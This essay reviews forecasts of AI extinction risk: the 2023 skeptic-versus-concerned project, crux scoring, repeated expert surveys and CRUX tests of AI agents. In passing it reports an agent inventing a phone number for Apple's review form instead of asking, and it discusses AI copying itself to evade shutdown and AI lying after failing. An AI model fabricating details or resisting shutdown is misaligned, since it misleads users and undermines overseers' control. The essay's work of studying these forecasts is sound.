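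Some skeptics also gave reasons for changing their forecasts. One began to worry about a period in which AI systems would be gaining control but would not yet be clearly superior to people, and went from 0.4% to 1.1%. Another worked through a series of questions taken from Carlsmith, got an answer about a hundred times smaller than their original estimate, and halved that estimate. A third doubled a forecast more out of deference than persuasion, because most people's forecasts were higher.

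This is a fuller record of updates and reasons than any debate, thread or essay about AI risk has produced. It shows that people responded to one another's points, but the responses were small and went in both directions.

### What a crux is worth

The participants and organizers came up with about 250 possible cruxes, nearly all of which would be resolved by 2030. The organizers turned the best into 33 questions that took about ten minutes each to forecast and four that took about an hour each. For each question, participants gave the probability that the event would happen and the probability of catastrophe if it did (a conditional forecast). The organizers then calculated the probability of catastrophe that each person's forecasts implied if the event didn't happen.

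To rank the questions, they used value of information, which measures how much someone expects to learn about catastrophe from the answer. It is based on the log score, which is the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to whatever happened. Suppose a person's estimate ought to move from p to q. By moving, they can expect to improve their score by

K(q, p) = q × log(q/p) + (1 − q) × log((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

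If D is the catastrophe and C the possible crux, the value of information weights this gain by the chance of each answer:

P(C) × K(P(D | C), P(D)) + (1 − P(C)) × K(P(D | not C), P(D)).

Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of Alice, who puts the chance of catastrophe at 20%. She sees a 35% chance that by 2030 AI will copy itself and avoid shutdown. If it does, her estimate will rise to 28%. To be consistent, she must then expect it to fall to 15.7% if it doesn't. Using logarithms to base 10, the two gains are 0.00797 and 0.00267, so the question is worth

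0.35 × 0.00797 + 0.65 × 0.00267 ≈ 0.0045.

An oracle who told Alice whether the catastrophe would happen would be worth 0.217 to her, so the question is worth about 2% of an oracle. The project's percentages are easy to misread because even a question with this low a percentage would move Alice's forecast by eight percentage points in one direction or four in the other. For the median concerned participant, the most valuable question was worth 5.3% of an oracle, and for the median skeptic, 9.5%.

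Questions about shocking events also score low on this measure if the forecaster considers the events very unlikely. One question was whether AI would cause two disasters by 2030, the second much larger than the first. If that happened, the median skeptic's risk estimate would rise to 1.3%, more than ten times its original level. But skeptics saw only about a 0.25% chance of such disasters, so they expected to learn very little from the question.

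### Why nobody can expect to be persuaded

Alice's two possible future estimates, weighted by their probabilities, average out to her present one: 0.35 × 28% + 0.65 × 15.7% = 20%. Anyone with consistent forecasts can expect to change their mind, but can't expect their estimate to rise or fall on average, because if they did, they should have adjusted it already.

One skeptic's estimate was 0.000001%, or one in a hundred million. During a call, they guessed that they had about a 50% chance of changing it in the next seven years, almost certainly upward. "Then the obvious occurred to me," they wrote, "maybe that means my forecast is too low." They multiplied it by ten, and later by ten again.

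The same rule limits how much skeptics can expect their estimates to rise. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently think there's more than a 10% chance they'll ever raise it to 1%, because 10% of 1% is already 0.1%.

People can, however, expect an opponent to change their mind without contradicting themselves. A skeptic who is almost sure that some alarming event won't happen by 2030 will expect the concerned camp to become slightly less worried when it doesn't. A concerned person who thinks the event is quite likely will expect the skeptics to become much more worried. Each can expect the other to move because they disagree about how likely the event is.

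### The best crux and its five percent

The question with the most potential to narrow the gap was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models could make workable plans to copy themselves, acquire resources and evade being switched off outside the lab. METR, then called ARC Evals, tests AI models for dangerous abilities. The question was the best crux for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a skeptic and a concerned participant, counting the quick and the longer version together.

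For this question, the most typical pair was Blake, a skeptic, and Yael, from the concerned group.

| | Blake | Yael | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the answer is yes | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Chance of catastrophe now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| If the answer is yes | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| If the answer is no | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

If testers found these abilities, the gap between Blake's and Yael's estimates would widen, because Yael's would rise by nearly eight percentage points and Blake's would barely move. The gap would narrow if testers found nothing. Their combined forecast gives a 22% chance that testers will find the abilities, so the expected gap in 2030 is about 21.7 points, one point less than in 2023. Rosenberg and colleagues put the reduction in disagreement at 5.35%, using a measure that also takes the odds into account.

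Much of the expected narrowing therefore comes from the possibility that nothing happens and Yael becomes a little less worried. This is far from the double crux CFAR describes, in which the answer brings one parent over to the other's view of school uniforms.

In principle, a crux could do much better. Suppose Alice puts the chance of catastrophe at 1% and Bob puts it at 40%, but they agree that it is 90% likely if AI transforms the economy by 2030 and less than 1% likely otherwise. They disagree only because Alice sees a 1% chance of such a transformation and Bob sees a 44% chance. Waiting until 2030 would remove almost all of their disagreement. In the real project, the two sides disagreed both about what would happen and about what it would mean for the risk.

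Even members of the same camp read the METR question differently. Five concerned participants would have raised their estimates by 5 to 20 points if the answer had been yes. Ume, also concerned, would have dropped from 60% to 3%. Ume reasoned that nobody would test a dangerous system so openly, and that a system that showed its testers these abilities would probably be on our side. Kim, a skeptic, would have gone from 0.02% to 5% because Kim feared an AI that spreads like a virus.

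### Whether they understood each other

Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for the lasting disagreement. The simplest, which the critics had also given for the tournament's result, was that people hadn't engaged enough or hadn't understood the other side.

After the project, everyone listed the three best arguments on each side. The two groups' lists matched fairly well. Both groups wrote that skeptics think extinction requires many things to go wrong, killing everyone is hard, and the case for worry is mostly theoretical. Both also wrote that the concerned group thinks alignment is difficult, progress is fast, and competition makes developers careless.

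One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the project noticed that the skeptics' version of the concerned case left out a leading point from the concerned group's own list, that survival requires many things to go right. Soares had made much the same point against Carlsmith's six steps.

The organizers asked participants how satisfied they were with the other group, but not directly whether they felt understood. Seven of the 11 skeptics and six of the 11 concerned participants said they were satisfied or very satisfied, but some people on both sides complained of being misunderstood. The report calls the evidence against this explanation "moderate" in its summary and "strong" in its conclusion. "Moderate" seems right, because people who can list an opponent's arguments may still not see why the opponent finds them convincing.

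### Expectations for 2030

The small value of the best cruxes suggests that the camps differed in more than their expectations for AI over the next few years. If those expectations were the only difference, events would soon bring the camps together. The table gives each group's median forecasts for six of the questions. Each median is taken separately, so a row may not describe any one person's views.

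| Event by 2030 | Its probability: concerned | Its probability: skeptics | Catastrophe if yes / if no: concerned | Catastrophe if yes / if no: skeptics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates | 20% | 3% | 6% / 32% | 0.10% / 0.10% |
| The tournament's median superforecaster puts AI extinction at 5% or more | 30% | 5% | 28% / 17% | 1.00% / 0.02% |
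| Two major powers are officially at war for a year | 11.5% | 2% | 40% / 19% | 0.20% / 0.12% |
| Most people who have studied it carefully accept a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% | 5% | 2% / 24% | 0.10% / 0.10% |
| Top superforecasters are 90% sure that technology able to kill everyone will exist by 2100 | 40% | 20% | 25% / 25% | 0.75% / 0.19% |
| The US economy grows by an average of at least 4% a year | 25% | 10% | 25% / 25% | 0.10% / 0.10% |

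The two camps needed different evidence to change their minds. The concerned group wanted to know whether anyone would solve alignment, but the answer would not move the median skeptic. Skeptics were looking for evidence of deadly technology, or of an AI seizing power or swinging an election. More evidence on the question one camp cared about most would therefore do little to persuade the other.

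Six questions had no value for the median person in either group. They included whether AI would speed up economic growth, whether the government would require testing before release, and whether AI would become a partisan issue. People argue about all three at length. Debating them may be worthwhile for other reasons, but the result suggests that it won't do much to resolve disagreement about extinction risk.

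For each camp, the most valuable question to be settled by 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The concerned group's question was about five alignment researchers: Christiano, Soares, Ngo, Neel Nanda and Rohin Shah. News that most of the five had become much less worried would have greatly reassured the group. Of the nine skeptics who answered this question, seven would not have changed their views at all. One of them, Gus, pointed out that these researchers already thought very differently from him and hadn't convinced him so far. The concerned group was somewhat more willing to learn from superforecasters, but still trusted their own kind of expert far more.

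Rosenberg and colleagues think people mostly treated a change of mind by someone they trust as a sign of strong new evidence, which would be reasonable. But nine of the 11 skeptics were superforecasters from the tournament, so their most valuable question was partly about what they and their peers would decide. If everyone in a group waits for the others to change their minds, an outside argument has to be strong enough to persuade the first person on its own.

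The question about alignment researchers would also probably push the camps further apart. Riley, who was concerned, started at 30% and would have dropped to 15% if the researchers relented or risen to about 34% if they didn't. Claire, a skeptic, would have stayed at one in a billion either way. Both thought the researchers probably wouldn't relent.

### The next thousand years

The camps agreed more about the distant future. The median skeptic gave a 90% chance, and the median concerned participant an 88% chance, that by 2100 AI would outperform people at thinking in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. Skeptics therefore expected powerful AI but doubted that it would kill everyone so soon.

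At one participant's suggestion, the organizers also asked about a wider set of bad outcomes. These were extinction caused by AI, the loss of half the world's population, and a fall in human well-being to a very low level, whether through accident, misalignment or deliberate misuse.

| When one of these outcomes happens | Concerned median | Skeptical median |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
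| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not in the next thousand years | 60% | 70% |

The main idea of 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) is that even some skeptics see a real chance of catastrophe within a thousand years. Several skeptics called their own estimates worryingly high. One thought policies should be the same whether the chance of losing most of humanity is 1% or 25%.

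But the survey found this agreement by using a later deadline and a broader definition. A skeptic who fears a surveillance state in 2300 and a concerned person who fears extinction in 2045 can both add to the total, even though they fear different things. On the narrower question of whether a powerful AI would intentionally cause extinction by 2100, the median was 12% for the concerned group and about 0.02% for the skeptics. Also, nobody has a track record of forecasting as far ahead as the year 3000.

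The survey is more useful for showing when the two accounts diverge. The concerned group's median date for AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the skeptics' was 2450. Three skeptics said it would never happen. Skeptics said the delay after powerful AI arrives would be long because many important tasks would still need people, robots would lag behind software, and societies might decide not to use what they had built. The median skeptic gave a 20% chance that people would develop powerful AI by 2100 but not deploy it widely, compared with 4% for the concerned group.

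Participants disagreed about both the likelihood of rapid economic growth and what it would imply about AI risk. The concerned group gave a 43% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070, while the skeptics gave 2%. Across both groups, ten people thought such growth would be a sign of greater danger, eight thought it would be a sign of less, and four thought it irrelevant. Some took a boom as proof that powerful AI exists, while others took it as proof that people can control it. Two people could therefore debate growth forecasts without realizing that they would draw opposite conclusions from the same boom.

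### Different starting points

The last explanation is that the camps disagreed about how to think about the future in general. Skeptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly and that predictions of upheaval usually fail, while the concerned group started from what happened to other large animals when a more intelligent species arrived. Both accepted that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. Skeptics thought it was the claim that humanity will die out after surviving for hundreds of thousands of years, and the concerned group thought it was the claim that humanity will survive alongside machines much smarter than itself.

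The groups also differed over long theoretical arguments. Blake said on a call that "whenever theory hits reality, reality usually overwhelms theory," except perhaps when the theory is solidly based on something like mathematics. The concerned participants were more willing to follow an argument through several steps without seeing each one confirmed.

This explanation fits a lot of what people said, and it resembles the divide that Field and others found with different methods. It is the hardest of the four to test. The project didn't measure anyone's general attitude to theory, so the researchers had to infer it from discussions about AI. One commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary objected that a real difference in worldview should show up on other subjects. The commenter wrote that if the concerned group trusts long arguments only about AI, they may be making an exception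 for an idea they are attached to.

Another commenter offered a simpler reason. Someone who predicts a break with history needs a theory of why it will happen, while someone who expects continuity can just point to the past. The first commenter accepted this but thought it didn't help the concerned camp, because complicated arguments about the future are usually wrong, whatever the reason for them. He added that the superforecasters had little to lose by moving to 2% or 3%, while people who have devoted their careers to AI safety have a lot to lose. That asymmetry is real, but a forecaster's reputation also depends on not falling for alarming stories.

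### Selection, effort and the choice of questions

The result is less surprising given how FRI chose the skeptics. These forecasters had already spent four months in a tournament with AI experts and still put the chance of extinction below 1%. A superforecaster whom those experts had persuaded would not have qualified. The project therefore shows how hard it is to persuade people who have already resisted the arguments once, but it provides little evidence about people hearing them for the first time, like Gates's interviewees or the newcomers at Harvard. With only 11 people on each side, one or two different recruits could also have changed the medians.

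The objection that participants put in too little effort is weaker. The skeptics worked ten hours a week and their median rose by 0.02 points, so another 80 hours seems unlikely to have brought them near 20%. The concerned participants worked less than half as long, but most already knew the subject well. A more serious limit is that participants spent most of their time reading, writing and forecasting. They had one call every two weeks, so each person had only about four hours of live conversation with opponents, spread over several people. Christiano and Yudkowsky, however, talked for much longer and still found little to bet on.

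The participants in 2023 also had little new evidence to discuss. The scientists who answered Isch and colleagues had at least run studies with their adversaries, while these participants could only exchange arguments and wait for news. The news seems to have changed the concerned group's views at least as much as the arguments did.

The strongest objection is to the choice of questions, because the 5% figure depends on it. The figure also applies to only one question at a time. If METR raised the alarm, an AI wrote and released a better AI without being asked, and two disasters followed, a skeptic's estimate might change much more than any single forecast suggests. Rosenberg and colleagues didn't ask about combinations of events, so nobody knows how much of the gap all the evidence available in 2030 would close.

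The wording of a crux also mattered, because the two camps could picture different events. Asked to imagine that METR had found dangerous abilities, a skeptic might picture a technicality, while a concerned person might picture an AI defying a government. A crux also won't settle much if one side distrusts the judges. Eve, a skeptic, thought safety organizations would have strong incentives to conclude that the criteria had been met, and Open Philanthropy researchers, or a similar panel, would decide which other organizations counted as similar to METR.

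Ten minutes was also too short for some of the questions. In the quick forecasts, the concerned group's median estimate of catastrophe rose to 37% if AI caused the two escalating disasters. When the same group spent about an hour on essentially the same question, their median was 17%, lower than their original estimate. One possible reason is that early disasters could frighten governments into acting, but individual answers ranged from 6% to 90%.

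People may not know how they would react to events. Concerned participants generally said that new AI policies would change their estimates very little. But after politicians and the public began to take AI seriously in the spring of 2023, three of these participants lowered their estimates, one of them by half. If people underestimate how much news will change their estimates, the camps could converge or drift apart faster than their own forecasts imply.

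Most of the questions will have answers by 2030, and Rosenberg and colleagues ask how far to trust the side that does better on them about 2100. Early results from the 2022 tournament are discouraging. FRI's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts did about equally well on 38 questions settled by mid-2025, and that accuracy on them did not correlate with people's views on existential risk.

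## Resolved forecasts, repeated surveys and joint tests

The tie between superforecasters and domain experts on the 2022 tournament's first 38 questions hides a gap on the ones about what AI would be able to do. Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, and superforecasters were further off. On average they had given the actual results a 9.7% chance, compared with 24.6% for the experts, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

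| What AI achieved | Chance superforecasters gave it | Chance experts gave it |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal level at the Math Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts gave each result two to four times the probability that superforecasters did. If the four results were independent, they would together favor the experts by a factor of about 65 (2.3 × 3.5 × 2.2 × 3.7). But all four happened largely because language models improved faster than people in 2022 expected, so the true factor is probably closer to what a single question would give.

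The experts did worse than the superforecasters on green technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, the superforecasters expected $4.50, and the actual price was $7.50. The experts also overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air by more than the superforecasters did. Expecting rapid change therefore made the experts more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate technology, which helps explain why the two groups tied overall.

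Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen. This gives some support to the skeptics' assumption that the world changes slowly, although that assumption led them to wrong forecasts about AI.

### Asking the same people again

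Scoring old forecasts shows who was right, but researchers have to survey the same people again to learn whether anyone changed their mind afterward. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), also run by the Forecasting Research Institute, is a three-year series of surveys of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public.

In the summer of 2025, panelists used the Technological Richter Scale to forecast how much AI would matter by 2040. The writer Nate Silver devised the scale to rank technologies by their effect on society. Credit cards are at level 7 ("technology of the decade"), electricity at 8 (the century), agriculture at 9 (the millennium) and the rise of humans at 10 (the epoch). Each panelist gave a probability for every level, and the probability-weighted average is that panelist's expected level. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update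 Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the answers panelists gave when surveyed again in April and May 2026.

| Group | Expected level, summer 2025 | Expected level, spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The gap between experts and superforecasters roughly halved, from 0.36 to 0.17, without any organized debate between them. In 2025, superforecasters most often rated "technology of the decade" as the likeliest level. By 2026, they most often chose "technology of the century", which was also the experts' usual choice.

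By contrast, eight weeks of paid argument in 2023 had moved the median skeptic's estimate of catastrophe from 0.10% to 0.12%. The two results concern different people and different questions, so they don't establish that nine months of news changed minds more than discussion could. The panelists also presumably read arguments about AI during those nine months, and nobody can survey a comparison group that had no news of AI in that time.

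Most panelists changed their forecasts little. Of the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, 74% stayed within one level of their first forecast, 15% raised it by more than that and 11% lowered it by more than that. Since people moved in both directions, some of the changes may have been noise.

Those who did raise their expectations may not have raised them enough. In the spring survey, panelists also forecast how long a software task AI can complete 80% of the time, as measured by METR. Task length is the time a human would need to do the work. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. Before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a new Anthropic model.

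Some LEAP questions are also harder to interpret than they look. Panelists forecast when most of the panel would agree that artificial general intelligence exists. The median expert's answer was 2050, conditional on this happening before 2100. Someone who expected the technology in 2040 could still give that answer if they thought their colleagues would take ten years to agree that it existed. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* objected to how the launch report had presented a similar question, where people were predicting the panel's later judgment. The institute then revised the report, which was a clearer concession than most exchanges about AI forecasts have produced.

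The main limitation is that the scale measures impact, not risk, so a person can decide that AI will matter as much as electricity without becoming more afraid of it. Superforecasters raised their expectations the most, but 69.8% of them thought AI's overall effect on the United States over the next 20 years would be positive, compared with 57.5% of experts and 42% of the public.

### A prediction both camps got wrong

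The joint essay of November 2025 allows a different kind of test because people from both camps signed the same predictions. One prediction, in the text Asterisk published, was that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029 and that AI systems in early 2029 would "not be able to independently discover new science."

Ten months later, in September 2026, OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to a Millennium Prize problem, one of a handful of famous math problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. By October, AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems, according to *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026).

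Few readers in 2025 would have taken the sentence to allow for AI answering questions that had defeated mathematicians for generations. The authors could reply that mathematics may not count as science, that people may have chosen which problems the AI worked on, and that they had said only that the world would "probably" look this way. Because they gave no numerical probability, readers cannot judge how wrong they were.

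Other forecasters also thought AI was unlikely to solve a Millennium Prize problem soon. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of these problems by 2040. Spread evenly over 15 years, that is about 6% a year. A December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers found a median date of about 2054 for a similar achievement. Todd gave it a 7% chance by the end of 2027. He names Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, as one of the few who predicted it, in a July 2025 forecast that Marcus called "pure fantasy".

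A forecast can look more reliable than it is when opponents agree on it. Narayanan and Kapoor had reasons to expect slow progress, while Kokotajlo and his colleagues expected fast progress that would mostly come later. Both sides signed this prediction, so neither can use the mathematics results to show that the other was wrong about it.

The essay's other predictions have held up better. It said AI might match experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028. By the end of 2025, AI had passed the human baseline on one of the benchmarks the essay named, RE-Bench, a set of machine learning research problems. The essay also said AI might still fumble simple errands in 2029, and AI did fumble them in tests in 2026.

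### Scoring the forecasts of the past two years

In an October 2026 article, Todd checked who had foreseen the previous 18 months of AI progress. He concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it the most, and that AI experts had done better but still expected slower progress than occurred. He found company leaders slightly too optimistic, estimating that what they said would happen in six months usually took between six and 18. A year earlier, Murphy and colleagues had noted that the great majority of LEAP forecasts fell far short of those leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence, which has not arrived.

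Todd also scored a forecast of his own. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would get 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. It had reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. He blames two mistakes. First, he assumed that progress, which had sped up in 2024, would fall partway back to its old rate. Second, he treated a rise from 2% to 4% as comparable to a rise from 10% to 12%, when a rise from 10% to 20% was the better comparison.

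Todd had publicly argued for short timelines, and he chose which forecasts to discuss. But he criticizes his own numbers and explains the errors, which most participants in the AI debate have avoided doing. He also reports a success for people who expected less dramatic change. Most forecasters, including him, expected AI to have no large effect on economic growth or employment by now, and he says they were right.

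A survey at the start of 2025 produced better forecasts for that year. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, analyzed answers from 421 people, most of them in the concerned camp. About three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that AI able to do every job would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction.

| Forecast for the end of 2025 | Median | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
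| RE-Bench (human experts = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repairs) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.625% |

The concerned camp could take credit for the first two rows. But respondents who expected such AI by 2030 scored about the same as those who expected it later, with the later group ahead by a margin small enough to be chance. As Epoch AI points out, people can agree about next year's benchmark scores and disagree about what the scores mean. One person may expect high scores to lead quickly to AI that can do whole jobs, while another may think the tests leave out most of what makes a job hard.

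### How the "AI 2027" authors revised their dates

The AI Futures Project included many figures in *AI 2027* that its authors could later check. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was at about 65% of the scenario's pace. AI companies' revenue was slightly ahead of the scenario, while software-repair scores were behind it.

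In the scenario, AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027, about 21 to 33 months after publication. Dividing those figures by the 65% figure gives 32 to 51 months, or late 2027 to mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo then allowed for slower growth in computing power and staff, and got mid-2028 to mid-2030. At that point, Kokotajlo's median date for full coding automation was 2029, and Lifland's was in the early 2030s.

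They were grading their own work, and the result depends on how they averaged the predictions. Grouping them by category gave 58% to 66%, while counting each separately gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. They also found that AI was speeding up AI research by less than the scenario assumed. This finding matters more than a company's revenue, because the whole scenario depends on AI accelerating its own development. In July they added that newer data put the overall pace nearer to 75%.

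Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their dates later during 2025 and earlier again in 2026, and most other forecasters who publish dates did the same. Careful forecasters ought to revise in both directions like this, though critics could call it indecision. Someone whose estimates always move in the same direction should have moved further the first time. These forecasters moved their dates later when the evidence was disappointing and earlier when it wasn't. The similar timing of their revisions also suggests that they were responding to the same developments in AI, though they read one another's work and some may have been copying the others.

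Some people less inclined to expect rapid progress have also said that results changed their forecasts. François Chollet, an AI researcher known for deflating optimistic predictions, said in 2025 that his timelines had shortened. According to *A tournament tried to test how well experts could forecast AI progress* (2025), his reason was that researchers had made big progress on what he saw as the main obstacles to general intelligence.

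The forecaster Robert de Neufville wrote in 2025 that the best language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters, partly because they seemed poor at producing new insights. His *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) said that AI's solutions to open mathematical problems had shown this was "clearly no longer the case". He thought AI forecasters were now close to the best people. He works with a company that makes an AI forecaster, so he has an interest in the conclusion, but the rankings in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest, support him. In August 2026, AI systems held five of the top ten places, including first.

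This bears on Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that AI won't meaningfully beat trained teams of people at forecasting geopolitical events. Matching skilled individuals doesn't refute that prediction. Since they count the tools people use as part of human ability, they could also say that AI should compete against a team with an AI assistant. That position is consistent, but as the assistants improve, it becomes harder to design a contest that would prove the prediction wrong.

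### CRUX and the test of an app

CRUX (Collaborative Research for Updating AI eXpectations) is the closest thing so far to the early measures promised in the joint essay. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues introduced it in *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities* as a project to give AI agents long, messy real-world tasks and study in detail what they do.

They argue that benchmarks can overstate or understate what AI systems can do. If a task is precise enough for a computer to grade, a company can also train on it, so scores may rise faster than usefulness. An agent may also fail a benchmark because of a trivial obstacle, such as a CAPTCHA, that a person could clear in seconds. Open-ended tests avoid these problems, but each has a sample size of one or two, and experts have to judge the result.

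For the first test, in 2026, an agent had to build a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. It made a breathing-exercise app and submitted it within 45 minutes. Apple approved it ten days later. The agent needed avoidable help once, because it couldn't find login details the researchers had already given it. It also invented a phone number for Apple's review form instead of asking for the real one.

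Both camps could cite this result, because an AI did nearly all of a job that involves forms, rules and other people's systems, but made something up when it should have asked. The joint essay had warned that an AI told to book a flight might fail and then lie about it.

### Can AI do research?

The second test addressed a central question in the dispute, whether AI can do AI research. Kokotajlo and his colleagues expect progress to accelerate dramatically once it can, so the evidence should matter to them. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two research papers that were not yet public. One question was about measuring and controlling a language model's personality traits. The other was about detecting when a model that analyzes tables of data has become unreliable. The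 agents had six days and thousands of dollars of computing, and researchers from the original teams then graded the agents' papers.

Before the runs, twelve of the project's collaborators predicted the outcome.

| Expectation | Result |
|---|---|
| A 30% chance (median) of a paper good enough for a "weak accept" | Both rejected, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6 |
| A 60% chance (median) of some finding that would interest the original authors | A few minor ones |
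| 10 of 12 expected shortcuts a skilled researcher would avoid | Agents dropped good ideas after small, weak experiments |
| 9 of 11 expected errors the agent couldn't get out of | Agents solved every technical problem but one |
| 7 of 11 expected selective reporting of results | No sign of hidden or misrepresented experiments |

The agents were good engineers but poor judges of research. One planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other tried several ways of detecting unreliable predictions, failed, and wrote a paper arguing that this kind of detector could not work. Viet Nguyen, one of the original authors, called this a "proof by example" fallacy. AI reviewers pointed out many of the flaws that the human experts later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Both agents finished with more than half of their main budget unspent.

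Collecting predictions in advance was an improvement on most arguments about AI, and it showed that the collaborators had been too pessimistic about engineering. But two-thirds of them said that a failure might be due to the software the model worked through, so many had an explanation for failure before the test began. Kirgis and colleagues therefore repeated one experiment with an OpenAI model in OpenAI's own software, and saw similar failures.

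Other objections are harder to answer. The study covered only two papers. The graders had already answered the same questions in their own way, and they knew that an AI had written what they were reading. One grader belonged to the core CRUX team. Anthropic had restricted its strongest available model's abilities in AI research, so the team couldn't test it. The collaborators also disagreed about whether the agents had failed through lack of creativity, bad reasoning or an inability to let go of an idea.

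Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself into a runaway superintelligence, and that this could have affected the study's design or interpretation. Narayanan and Kapoor conceived the project. The collaborators include Toner, who led the report on the CSET workshop, and staff of the UK AI Security Institute. Many collaborators have different expectations from the core team, but none of them wrote *AI 2027*. CRUX therefore has a mixed team led by one side. It is not yet an adversarial collaboration, though Kirgis and colleagues invite one for later studies.

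In a stricter version, Kokotajlo and Narayanan would choose the research questions together and write down how a success or a failure would change their forecasts. Without that, someone who expects rapid self-improvement can blame a failure in July on the limits of a model that will soon be obsolete, and a skeptic can dismiss a success the following year as the wrong kind of research.

Results for a newer model already cast some doubt on the July study's conclusions. In preliminary tests by P-Zero Research, Claude Opus 5 matched human experts in "research taste", meaning judgment about which ideas and experiments are worth pursuing. Poor judgment of this kind was one of the main reasons the CRUX agents failed.

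The two results don't flatly contradict each other, because P-Zero used tasks with verifiable results, whereas the CRUX agents had to produce a paper that a specialist would find worth reading. Open problems in mathematics are closer to P-Zero's tasks, because others can check a proof. The remaining disagreement is about work whose quality only an expert can judge, and whether AI needs to do that work well before it can greatly speed up its own development. Kirgis and colleagues concede that it may not need to.

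### From what AI can do to whether it is dangerous

Resolved forecasts and tests like these can settle what AI was able to do by a certain date. For example, they have made it much harder to argue that language models can't solve original problems. They have done far less to settle the risk of catastrophe, partly because many skeptics never based their low estimates on AI staying weak. Even the median skeptic in the 2023 project expected AI to outperform people at nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100. If that happens decades earlier than expected, such a skeptic would have to revise their timeline but may see no reason to raise their 0.12% estimate of the risk.

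The events of 2026 also gave each camp the kind of evidence it cares about most. The concerned camp expects danger to come from what AI is capable of, and it can point to the mathematics. Narayanan and Kapoor expect both benefits and dangers to depend on how people use AI, and they can point to an economy that still looks fairly normal. Participants in the CSET workshop had worried that new data would fit both views, and so far it does.

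A few resolved questions are more directly about danger. In the survey that Epoch AI analyzed, the median forecaster gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its own rating of the risk from AI help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons from "medium" to "high" during 2025. OpenAI did raise it. Forecasters had doubted that AI could give much help to people with only basic training. The result surprised them in the direction the concerned camp would expect, but it is evidence about people misusing AI, not about whether an AI would pursue aims of its own.

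The tournament's next questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters put the probability at 1% and experts at 9%. The result will favor the experts by a factor of nine if he has, but the superforecasters by a factor of only about 1.1 (0.99/0.91) if he hasn't. Either way, it will be evidence about who understands the pace of AI, and people will still have to decide how much that should count when judging the same forecasters' predictions about extinction.

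Surveys can ask about the risk directly. In a wave described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, LEAP panelists estimated the chance that AI will directly cause a catastrophe killing more than 10% of the world's population, and the chance of smaller disasters. If the institute asks the same people these questions again in a year or two, it can check whether the superforecasters who raised their forecasts of AI's impact also raised their estimates of these risks.
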